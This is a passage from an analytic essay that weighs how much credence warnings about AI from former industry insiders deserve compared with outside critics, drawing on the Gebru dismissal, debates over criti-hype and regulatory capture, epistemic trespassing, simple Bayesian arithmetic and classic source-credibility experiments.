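Farrell suspects that repentant executives want to return the industry to its founders' good intentions, perhaps by putting the engineers back in charge and adding a little regulation. Kelley calls such solutions "circular". One of her examples is Sridhar Ramaswamy, an advertising executive at Google who grew cynical about the company's privacy policies and started another search engine, one without ads.

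Not all insiders' proposals fit the charge of making insiders indispensable. Tero Karppi and David Nieborg studied public statements by former Facebook executives, investors and engineers, and found that many suggested people disconnect, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Facebook confessions*. Karppi and Nieborg thought this advice unrealistic because Facebook had become as hard to avoid as the telephone, but following it would hardly require the help of former engineers. The "Right to Warn" letter fits the charge better, since all four of its demands concern what AI companies' staff may say and to whom.

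Outside critics also recommend more of what they do. Farrell tells defectors to pass their speaking invitations to activists. After leaving Google, Gebru called for more independent research while raising money for an independent research institute. These may be excellent ideas, but their proponents' self-interest is a reason to examine them more closely. That self-interest is only weak evidence about whether the harms the critics warn of are real.

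### Timnit Gebru and Google

People who think that the wrong critics get heard often cite Gebru's departure from Google. Her disputed paper, written with the linguist Emily Bender and others, reviewed known problems with large language models (AI systems that produce text), including bias in the training data and the energy that training consumes. It reported no new experiments and cited 128 works. Simonite reports that Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru in November 2020 to retract the paper or take her name and her colleagues' names off it. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's flaws and told the manager to read it to Gebru but not to send it.

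Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable. She also emailed an internal group for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing that email. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said the paper fell below the company's standards, partly because it left out newer work on making models use less energy. Reviewers for an academic conference accepted the paper.

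Within two weeks of Gebru's dismissal, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition condemning it, and nine Democrats in Congress had written to the company. But in February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, and soon announced that language models would play a larger part in its search engine.

After Hinton left Google in 2023, he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker later compared his reception with Gebru's in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Whittaker had helped organise Google staff against a military contract and says the company forced her out in 2019, which it denies. She called Hinton's interviews a "redemption tour" by someone who had not supported colleagues when they took real risks. She said women,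 particularly women of colour, had raised the earliest and most specific concerns, but people found these easy to ignore until they could hear them "from the father".

Gebru and Whittaker both worked for Google, so they are insider defectors themselves. Their case is for people who object early and suffer for it, whether or not they ever worked for the company. If sacrifice makes a critic credible, Gebru should be at least as credible as Hinton, who left at 75 after a long career. But she did not foresee the full sacrifice. She told MIT Technology Review that she had thought Google might make her miserable enough to leave, but not that it would cut her off overnight.

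Gebru and Hinton also made different kinds of claims. Her paper described problems that other researchers could check at the time, while he forecast that AI might surpass and destroy humanity. A listener could reasonably find her claims better supported and still give his more attention, because the harm he described would be much greater. He also spoke after ChatGPT had made language models famous. Comparing these two cannot separate the effects of gender, race, rank, timing and subject.

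### Gender, race and rank

Research on workplaces gives some support to Whittaker's suspicion about gender. *Does power protect female moral objectors?* (Kundro and Rothbard, 2023) found that seniority protects men who raise moral objections better than it protects women who do. The paper reports four studies, one using records on 33,715 people. In one experiment, participants worked on a group task by chat while a fictitious teammate called either Kevin or Kate raised a moral objection to it (Academy of Management, 2022). Rothbard told Knowledge at Wharton that people saw powerful women who objected as out of control, not as cold or unfriendly.

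Similarly, in Simonite's account of Google, one researcher called Gebru's behaviour "very far outside the norm", citing her dispute with colleagues who had ignored her warning about a new text generator. But the evidence on how people judge angry women is mixed. A 2008 study found that people saw white women who got angry at work as less competent than white men who did. A later attempt to reproduce that result, *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women’s Workplace Anger*, found more positive reactions, possibly because attitudes had shifted with the #MeToo movement.

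There is much less evidence on race. In *When whistleblower retaliation backfires*, Kenny and Gaffney (2025) write that research on whistleblowing has generally overlooked it. They examine Chris Smalls, a Black manager who spoke out about an Amazon warehouse. In a leaked remark, a senior executive proposed making Smalls "the most interesting part of the story", and the plan to discredit him backfired on the company. Kenny and Gaffney chose this single case because the retaliation backfired, so we cannot infer from it how often whistleblowers lose credibility because of their race.

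These studies mostly measure how colleagues and employers treat people who object at work. None tested how the public judges the same warning about a technology when it comes from former employees of different genders, races or ranks, so applying their results to Gebru and Hinton is an extrapolation.

### When an insider confirms the warning

Even people who share Farrell's irritation have a reason to welcome late defectors, because an insider can confirm what outsiders have been saying. *Reject or Protect?* (2025), a set of studies on reports of workplace abuse, suggests that this helps most when listeners doubt the original speaker. In one experiment, 493 people heard either "Michael" or "Sabrina" make a recorded complaint about an abusive teammate, in identical words. They then rated from 1 to 5 how high a priority the case should get.

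| | Sabrina's complaint | Michael's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The only witness did not reply | 3.49 | 3.76 |
| The witness confirmed the complaint | 4.25 | 4.12 |

Without confirmation, people took Sabrina's complaint less seriously. Confirmation raised both ratings, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, which used a saved chat log instead of a witness, gave much the same result.

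A good record also helped. In a further experiment, all the participants heard the woman's voice. When they learned that investigators had checked two of her earlier reports and found them accurate, they gave her unconfirmed complaint an average rating of 3.95. They gave it the same rating when nobody had been able to check the earlier reports but a witness supported the new one. Without a confirmed record or a witness, the average was 3.17. An outside critic whose past warnings have proved accurate might therefore need an insider's support less, provided that someone has recorded how those warnings turned out.

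The witness in these experiments had seen the abuse. A defector with a memo showing that managers knew about a fault is in the same position, and gives the public a reason to take the early critics more seriously on other matters too. A defector who left after reading the critics' books and now repeats their argument adds no evidence for it, even if newspapers report it as new.

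## The case for giving insiders no extra weight

People who would give insiders no extra weight make three separate arguments. They argue that alarm about a technology can benefit the companies that make it, that building a technology does not teach people what it will do to society, and that a company with a thousand employees will almost always include someone who thinks the company is making a terrible mistake.

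### Alarm that helps the industry

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as threats. For example, a startup might announce that its software can steer what people buy and how they vote, and a critic might believe the claim and be alarmed by it, though neither has checked whether the software works. The AI researcher Yann LeCun (2023) praised Vinsel's essay and described criti-hype as work that draws on the hype of a technology's advocates and magnifies its imagined dangers.

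Former employees may be especially prone to criti-hype. Someone who has spent five years among colleagues who expect their product to transform the world may leave still expecting it to, having changed their mind only about whether the transformation will be good.

A harsher version of the argument holds that companies spread alarm on purpose. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. It argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril notes that a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission one did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated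 the industry leaders' words about extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. The timing fits a successful diversion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that ChatGPT, released in between, changed many people's minds about what AI might do.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made a different accusation in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). *Regulatory capture* means that an industry gets the rules to serve its own interests. Large companies can benefit from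 costly rules that smaller competitors can't afford. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $7 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.1% of it on compliance, but a startup with ten employees would probably close.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", and a week later Anthropic's chief executive published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

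This is a good answer for SB 53, because a law that binds only the largest companies can't protect them from small ones. It works less well for what AI companies have asked for since. According to Capital Brief, Amodei called in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, including the "open-weight" models that anyone can download and run. By September, Sacks was telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also objected to an approval process that would override product liability.

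A company's request for permission to coordinate is poor evidence of its motive. A would-be cartel would ask, but so would a company that was sincerely frightened, since slowing down alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead. The accusers also disagree about the effect of alarm, which Sacks blames for bringing regulation and Kayser-Bril for weakening it. Both could be right about different laws, but a theory that fits either outcome is hard to test.

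### What the charge predicts about people who resign

If warnings are a way to make AI companies richer, they should come mainly from people who own shares in those companies, and become less frequent when those people leave. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth before he criticised OpenAI. Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic, so a rise in the value of those shares would not have made him richer, whatever lay behind the publicity for his resignation.

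In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) extends this reply to people who never worked for the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also links to the record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, so it is hard to see how Amodei could have been protecting either company's market share.

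That is convincing evidence of sincerity, but it weakens the case for listening to insiders in particular. If Amodei was already worried in 2013, when he did not work in tech, his worry cannot have started with anything he saw inside an AI company. He has had years to change his mind since, so his continued worry deserves some weight. But Alexander also says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have never worked at one. If he is right, seeing the technology up close has done little to change how worried people are, and we may learn about as much about the danger of AI from a worried professor as from a worried employee.

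A resignation also doesn't rule out criti-hype, because an engineer who gives up a fortune may sincerely believe her company's exaggerated claims about its product.

Exposing hype also doesn't settle whether a technology is dangerous, because a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, a 2025 essay that is itself critical of AI, argues that dismissing talk of doom as advertising, as some critics do, is inadequate for understanding what AI is doing to people.

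### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and found neither benefit, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as his first example of someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where they lack competence.

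Ballantyne defines an expert in a field as someone who has enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Pauling was highly skilled, but in chemistry. Trespassing is harder to notice with what Ballantyne calls *hybridized questions*, which belong to several fields at once. One of his examples is the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Answering it requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so a palaeontologist who answers it alone is trespassing, even though the question is partly about fossils.

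Most forecasts about what a technology will do to society require expertise from more than one field. Whether AI will destroy humanity depends partly on how AI systems behave, which AI researchers study. It also depends on how companies compete, how governments respond to a crisis and how hard it is to make a biological weapon, and AI researchers have no special training in those subjects.

Ballantyne considers three ways a trespasser might defend their confidence:

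- The other field has no relevant evidence or skills. An AI researcher might say that no political scientist has ever studied a superintelligent machine. That is true, but it mostly suggests that nobody has good evidence, which is a reason for everyone to be less confident.
- The trespasser's own evidence settles the question. If it did, one would expect the argument among experts to have ended.
- The trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. Sometimes they do, but psychologists have found that this gets harder as the new task becomes less like the old one.

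He describes a 1941 experiment in which Cincinnati schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others. The new task was very similar to the old one. By contrast, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. The difference between training neural networks and predicting how parliaments will behave seems larger than the difference between doing sums in the street and doing them at school.

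People who make claims outside their expertise often don't notice their mistakes, because they lack the knowledge they would need to spot them. A defector's great confidence about the future of society is therefore little reason to believe the defector's predictions.

Ballantyne advises learning the other field, working with people who know it, or sticking to narrower claims. The battery engineer could make a conditional claim, such as "If electricians install these next to boilers, about one in a thousand will catch fire," without needing to know how often electricians do that. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know when to defer and to whom.

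This argument also counts against outside critics. A sociologist who says language models will never be able to plan is trespassing on computer science, just as an engineer who predicts mass unemployment is trespassing on economics.

### Three inventors who disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and he has put the chance that it will destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year, but LeCun is not worried.

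Hinton and LeCun both helped to invent the technology, so that is no reason to believe one over the other.

A listener might go with the majority, but two against one is weak evidence. Suppose that each of the three has a 60% chance of being right about whether AI is dangerous, and that each decides independently. The likelihood ratio for two alarmed inventors and one calm one is then:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} = 1.5$$

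That would raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 14%. The true figure is probably lower, since the three have known each other for decades and LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory.

Goldman's five kinds of evidence (arguments, agreement among experts, credentials, interests and track records) offer other ways to choose among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Credentials don't help, because all three share them. Interests favour Hinton and Bengio, who are alarmed, because LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, and presumably doesn't want governments to restrict it. But Hinton and Bengio have an interest too, since they have now staked their reputations on the danger and would be embarrassed to retract their warnings.

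Agreement among experts also gives some support to Hinton and Bengio, since many of the researchers in the 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. That support is weaker if those researchers picked up the view from Hinton and Bengio rather than working it out for themselves.

Goldman suggests that listeners who can't follow a technical dispute can still notice whether one side keeps answering the other's points while its own go unanswered. He thinks this is a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, which may show only that someone has been coached well.

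The remaining evidence is track records, which Goldman thinks are most impressive when a question has many possible answers. Engineers, for example, had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon, and nobody gets that right by luck. All three laureates have an excellent record of this kind, having worked on neural networks for years while most of their field expected little from the approach, and they were right. But their record is in judging what neural networks can learn, not what societies do with them. Hinton's early forecast of the end of radiology shows that someone can be right about the first and wrong about the second.

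### Why someone always warns

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees. If its product is safe, each has a 0.2% chance of warning the public anyway. If the product is dangerous, each has a 1% chance. A journalist who picked one employee in advance and then heard her give a warning would have fairly good evidence of danger. The likelihood ratio would be 5, enough to raise the estimated probability of danger from 10% to 36%.

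But the public doesn't pick an employee in advance. It hears from whoever comes forward. Even if the product is safe, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 will do so is:

$$1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

A warning is almost certain if the product is dangerous, but there is also an 86% chance of one if the product is safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1/0.86, or 1.16, so hearing that somebody has quit and raised the alarm should move a listener's estimate of the probability that the product is dangerous from 10% to about 11%.

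The number of people who come forward is much more informative. This company should expect about two warnings if its product is safe and ten if it is dangerous. Provided that employees decide independently and the listener hears about every warning, the likelihood ratios are:

| Employees who warn | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.02% |
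| 3 | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.04 | 10% |
| 8 | 130 | 94% |

Real listeners don't know how willing employees are to speak, so they shouldn't rely on the table's literal implication that a lone defector is reassuring because the other 999 employees said nothing. If fear of retaliation made every employee ten times less likely to warn, whether or not the product was safe, a safe product would produce at least one warning only 18% of the time and a dangerous one 63% of the time. Hearing of a warning would then raise the listener's estimate of the chance of danger to 28%. So a warning is stronger evidence of danger when it comes from a small company, or from one where speaking out is ruinous.

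Fortune (2026) traces a series of prominent departures from AI companies, beginning with Hinton's in May 2023 and ending with Coxon's. Two OpenAI researchers left a year after Hinton, and another left in February 2026. Alexander says dozens of other people have left AI companies to warn about the dangers or campaign against them. Nobody has measured how many people would have left in alarm if AI were safe, so we can't tell whether dozens is a lot.

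Selection is an even bigger problem with outside critics, because there are so many more of them. Among the millions of people who might comment on a new product, somebody will call it dangerous even if it is harmless.

The argument is a reason to discount the bare fact that someone is worried, but much less of a reason to discount the evidence that person brings. Three fires in a test of two hundred batteries are alarming however many people the company employs, unless the engineer who reported them picked the worst of a hundred test logs.

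### When several people agree

Eight warnings raised the listener's estimate to 94% only because the eight employees made up their minds separately. Suppose instead that the 1,000 employees form 125 groups of eight friends, and that each group warns or stays silent together, with the same probabilities as before. Eight warnings now come from a single group, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 130 to 1.8, and the listener's estimate rises only to 17%.

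The other seven friends are what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors, like followers who believe whatever their guru believes. The number of people who agree counts as evidence only to the extent that they judged independently.

A second opinion that is only partly independent still adds something if the second person would have had some chance of noticing the first one's mistake. Goldman describes two ways that can happen. The second person may have separate evidence, such as their own experiment. Or they may start from the first person's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. A few people who have done this can outweigh a much larger group who have not.

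The thirteen people behind the "Right to Warn" letter signed a single text, and eleven of them had worked at the same company, so a reader who counts thirteen separate warnings is almost certainly counting too many. Some may still have reached their view independently, through work that the others never saw, and the two from Google DeepMind had seen a different company. Asking each of them what they saw for themselves, and whether they were already worried before they took the job, would be more useful than counting signatures.

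Goldman also warns about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for money may all exaggerate their results to outsiders, so a layperson who consults five of them will hear the same exaggeration from each. Similar biases could affect AI engineers who are proud of what they have built, safety researchers whose grants depend on AI being seen as dangerous, and academics whose careers depend on criticising the industry.

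### Where the three views part

Part of this dispute is about fairness, such as whether a repentant executive deserves the invitations that an activist never got. The rest is mostly about three questions of fact.

The first question is whom audiences believe. Farrell and Whittaker object that insiders get more attention than the people who warned before them, but a large audience may still be sceptical. If listeners already discount what defectors say, telling them to discount it further would make their judgements worse.

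How much extra weight defectors deserve also depends on what they know that others cannot find out. They deserve more when only the company has the important facts, and much less when outside scientists can measure the harm themselves. The answer may well differ between industries.

The third is whether people who build a technology are better than others at judging its consequences. Ballantyne's argument suggests that they are not, at least when the consequences depend on politics or economics. If deep technical knowledge makes up for a lack of expertise in those fields, builders should make more accurate forecasts than well-informed outsiders, which can be tested by scoring both groups' forecasts.

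## Experiments on whom audiences believe

Experiments can help show whether the speaker's identity affects how much people believe a warning. A researcher gives two groups the same words, changes only the speaker, and compares what the groups think afterwards. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts drew a huge audience, but that does not show whether readers would have believed a professor who wrote the same thing. The classic experiments used physicists, politicians and activists as speakers, so applying the results to people who leave AI companies takes some guesswork.

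### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles. One was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine. Some students read that its author was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Others read that it came from Pravda, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. The other three articles, on antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas, also each had one source that most students trusted and one that most did not.

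Every article had two versions, which used essentially the same facts but reached opposite conclusions. Either source could plausibly have written either version. Five days earlier, the students had answered questions on the same topics in what they thought was a national opinion survey. In that survey, 94% rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions, the last four weeks after the reading. Each figure below is the percentage of readers whose opinions had moved towards an article's conclusion since before they read it, minus the percentage whose opinions had moved away.

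| Topic (trusted source / distrusted source) | Trusted, straight after | Distrusted, straight after | Trusted, four weeks later | Distrusted, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines (Oppenheimer / Pravda) | 36.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 13.9 |
| Steel shortage (planning board bulletin / right-wing columnist) | 22.9 | −3.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Antihistamines (medical journal / picture magazine) | 22.6 | 13.3 | 16.1 | 20.0 |
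| Cinemas (Fortune / film-gossip columnist) | 12.9 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| All topics | 23.0 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 14.0 |

Immediately after the reading, a net 9 of Oppenheimer's 25 readers had been persuaded, compared with a net zero of Pravda's 36. Across all four topics, the net share of readers persuaded was about 16 percentage points higher for the trusted sources, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The exception was the topic of cinemas, where the gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune, perhaps because students thought she knew the film business.

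Students learned about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 82% after reading a distrusted one. Those who read the article credited to Pravda had evidently understood it but did not accept its conclusion.

Hovland and Weiss pointed out that they had no neutral baseline, so the gap could come from Oppenheimer's prestige, from distrust of Pravda, or from both. The students also presumably thought Oppenheimer was better informed and more honest than Pravda, so the experiment can't separate expertise from trustworthiness. That is a serious limitation here, because leaving a company mostly affects how trustworthy someone seems. A former AI researcher and a professor of computer science are also much closer in credibility than Oppenheimer and Pravda were to American students in 1951, so the gap between them is probably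 a good deal smaller than 16 points.

### What is left after a month

Four weeks later, the trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Their persuasive effect had fallen by almost half, while that of the distrusted sources had roughly doubled. Such a delayed increase is called the *sleeper effect*.

Hovland and Weiss proposed that readers forget an article's contents at the same rate whoever wrote it, but gradually stop connecting the contents with the author. Someone who dismissed the submarine article because it came from Pravda may later remember a point about reactors but not where he read it. Among students who had at first disagreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name the source straight after reading, but only 55% could a month later.

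Later researchers found the effect hard to reproduce. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) describes Kumkale and Albarracín's 2004 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments. The effect had appeared only when people read the arguments before learning who was making them, as the Yale students did, because their booklets named each author at the end. The length of the delay made no clear difference. Many of the experiments were small, with a median of 27 people in the groups that had a reason to distrust the message. In a 1953 experiment, the effect disappeared when the experimenters reminded people of the source.

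Headlines about a resignation usually name the employee and the company before the reader gets to any argument. So a reader who distrusts a defector when the news breaks is unlikely to come to believe the warning later merely by forgetting who gave it.

A different effect may matter more for defectors. In the first of three experiments, Albarracín and colleagues showed 215 students two advertisements for an invented student party, one about its policies and one about its candidates. Some students saw strong policies from candidates with little credibility. Others saw impressive candidates with weak policies, such as cameras in the registrar's office so students could check the queue from home. The experimenters then asked questions that drew attention either to the candidates or to the policies, and measured opinions again about 45 minutes later.

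Students who had thought about the impressive candidates became more favourable to the party over that time, apparently because they forgot the weak policies sooner than they forgot the candidates. When students focused on strong policies from unimpressive candidates, the ordinary sleeper effect appeared. A later experiment found both patterns with a different topic and a two-week delay. If this carries over to warnings about technology, coverage that focuses on who resigned and barely explains why could leave readers more convinced by a weak argument after two weeks than they were at first.

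### Trust without a famous name

A well-known name like Oppenheimer's comes with fame and political associations, so it is hard to know which of these influenced the reader. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet, "24hr Nation", that nobody had an opinion about. In October 2020 they showed 2,497 Americans its logo. One group also read that the outlet had won an award for independent journalism, and another that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award". A week or so later, the first group read in a fictitious watchdog's report that the outlet met every standard of credibility, while the second read that it severely violated basic ones.

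The fabricated bad publicity lowered trust in the outlet by 0.55 points on a five-point scale compared with a group that had read nothing about it, and roughly half of the effect remained about six days later. But the outlet's reputation had no detectable effect on how far it changed people's minds with an editorial in favour of short-time work, in which the state pays part of the wages of employees on reduced hours. Reputation did seem to matter somewhat for editorials on gun control and tariffs, most clearly when the well-regarded outlet argued for the conservative side. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess had expected people to resist persuasion more on those partisan topics, and they describe their findings as mixed.

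They also found hints that people who read praise of 24hr Nation came to think slightly less of The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and USA Today. If trust in speakers works the same way, attention to defectors might reduce outside critics' credibility as well as their airtime, which would strengthen Farrell's complaint. The evidence is thin and concerns newspapers.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, found that highly credible sources usually persuade people more than less credible ones, but that high credibility can sometimes be a liability. In two experiments reported in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found that it could help, hinder or make no difference, depending largely on what the audience already thought. One explanation is that people who already agree with a message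 think up their own reasons for it when its advocate seems weak, but rely on the advocate when he seems strong. If so, a campaign group that writes to its own supporters may gain little by quoting a famous defector.

How much the audience cares also matters. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a message from a likable or an unlikable speaker who gave either two arguments or six. Students who expected to discuss the topic later found six arguments more persuasive than two, and the speaker's likability had no effect on them. Likability is different from credibility, but the theory behind the experiment predicts that any fact about the speaker will count for less when listeners have a reason to study the message. A defector's status should therefore matter more to people skimming headlines than to legislative committee staff drafting a bill.

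### Speaking against interest

In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal argued for stronger prosecutors. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, cites nine studies, including this one, for the finding that people who contradict expectations generally seem more honest, expert and impartial, and persuade more. A criminal has an obvious reason to want weak prosecutors, so when he asks for strong ones, listeners look for another explanation, and the most likely one is that his argument has merit. The hearsay exception for statements against interest relies on much the same reasoning.

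Wood adds that few of these studies measured what listeners had expected the speaker to say, and that the predicted effect did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the predictable side lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one listeners had no expectations about. This suggests that being predictable may not make lifelong critics of the technology industry less persuasive.

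Listeners may doubt a speaker's expertise or suspect bias, and Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define the two separately. A source's expertise is the correlation that people perceive between its reports and what later checks find. Its bias is whatever people think pushes the reports away from the truth in a particular direction. Listeners can correct for a bias they understand. If a battery company's spokesman always reports 20 fewer fires than there were, listeners who know this can take his report of 15 to mean 35. They cannot correct his reports if those bear no relation to the number of fires.

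Bias can itself arise in two ways, which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) distinguished in an experiment that Wood describes. A factory in a small western town was polluting the river. It could change its methods of waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change them gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer who was running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The experimenters varied two facts about him:

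- *His past.* He had been affiliated with either industrial or environmental interests. An environmentalist past gave people reason to suspect a *knowledge bias*, meaning that his own picture of the problem was slanted.
- *His audience.* He spoke either to the company's workers, or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. Speaking to environmentalists gave people reason to suspect a *reporting bias*, meaning that he was telling the crowd what it wanted to hear.

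Each suspicion made the speech less persuasive, but for a different reason. People who suspected a knowledge bias thought the lawyer was sincere but mistaken, while those who suspected a reporting bias doubted that he meant what he said.

The lawyer with an industrial past resembles an insider defector, and the one with an environmentalist past resembles an outside critic. Both gave the same warning about pollution, and the one with the industrial past persuaded more people. This is about the best direct comparison of the two kinds of critic in the classic experiments, but Wood reports only the direction of the difference, not its size. Also, the town was imaginary, the participants started out neutral, and the lawyer had not built the factory or given anything up.

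Defectors who resign no longer have a boss to please, so listeners have less reason to suspect them of a reporting bias, but resigning doesn't undo a knowledge bias they picked up at the company. Listeners may also see Kokotajlo, who has a background in AI safety, as they would the lawyer with the environmentalist past, as sincere but always likely to be alarmed.

### Mark Lynas's change of mind

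Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who has written two books on climate change, helped to lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops. He then changed his mind, and explained why in a talk at the Oxford Farming Conference in 2013. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), used extracts from the talk to test whether a story of conversion makes a speaker more persuasive. In the spring of 2017 they showed 727 American adults one of three videos:

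- In a 90-second video, Lynas gave four arguments for GM crops: they need less insecticide, they benefit farmers in poor countries, farmers are eager to have them, and they are safer and more precise than conventional breeding.
- In a video of about the same length, he first listed four things he used to believe about GM crops, called them myths, and then gave the same four arguments.
- In a video of just over three minutes, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He had been defending the science of climate change while ignoring the science on GM crops, and once he noticed the contradiction, he read the research.

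Lyons and colleagues tested two explanations for why a convert might be more persuasive. If conversion is a costly signal, viewers should find a convert more sincere, honest and expert, and believe him for that reason. Alternatively, the conversion story might make viewers look harder at the arguments and find them stronger. They tested both explanations using seven-point scales, and combined answers to five questions, such as whether people would be comfortable eating GM crops, into a single attitude score.

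Both conversion videos raised the perceived strength of the arguments by about 0.28 points compared with the plain video. They barely changed Lynas's credibility, which rose by 0.02 points with the short conversion video and 0.13 with the long one. Neither rise was statistically significant. To estimate how much each route contributed, Lyons and colleagues multiplied the change in each rating by the change in attitudes that went with one extra point on it. For the long video this gives:

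$$\text{argument strength: } 0.28 \times 0.53 \approx 0.15 \qquad \text{credibility: } 0.13 \times 0.046 \approx 0.006$$

The first figure is about a fifth of a standard deviation in attitudes, and the second is negligible. The effect through argument strength was just as large for the short conversion video, so viewers seem to have needed no account of how Lynas changed his mind. Overall, the conversion videos shifted attitudes about a tenth to a sixth of a standard deviation more than the plain one did. This is less than the separate figures suggest, because the effect that went through neither route was slightly negative.

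Lyons and colleagues conclude that conversion stories work through strong arguments rather than costly signals. If they are right, this counts against the view that a defector's sacrifice is what wins audiences over, but there are several reasons for caution.

Asked whether Lynas had changed his mind about GM crops, 54% of those who saw the plain video said yes, compared with 92% and 91% of those who saw the conversion videos. Because many viewers of the plain video had guessed that he was a convert, the comparison would understate any effect of hearing about the conversion on his credibility. The estimate's margin of error is also wide enough that the long video could have raised Lynas's credibility by as much as 0.35 points.

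It is also hard to tell whether viewers thought better of GM crops because they found the arguments stronger, or the reverse. They answered the attitude questions before they rated the arguments, and people who have just said they would happily eat GM crops may rate arguments in favour of them more highly. One of the items for argument strength asked whether the argument "helped me feel confident about GM crops", which is close to asking about the attitude itself. Assigning the videos at random does not resolve this, because how strong viewers found the arguments was not itself randomised.

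My biggest doubt would concern the myths.

In the plain video Lynas gave only arguments in favour, while in the other two he raised objections and rebutted them. Lyons and colleagues cite earlier research which found that messages that raise and rebut objections are generally more persuasive. A lifelong supporter of GM crops who listed the same four myths might have persuaded viewers just as well as Lynas, but no group saw such a speaker. If the rebuttals made those two videos more persuasive, an outside critic of AI could get the same benefit by setting out a company's best defence of its product and answering it.

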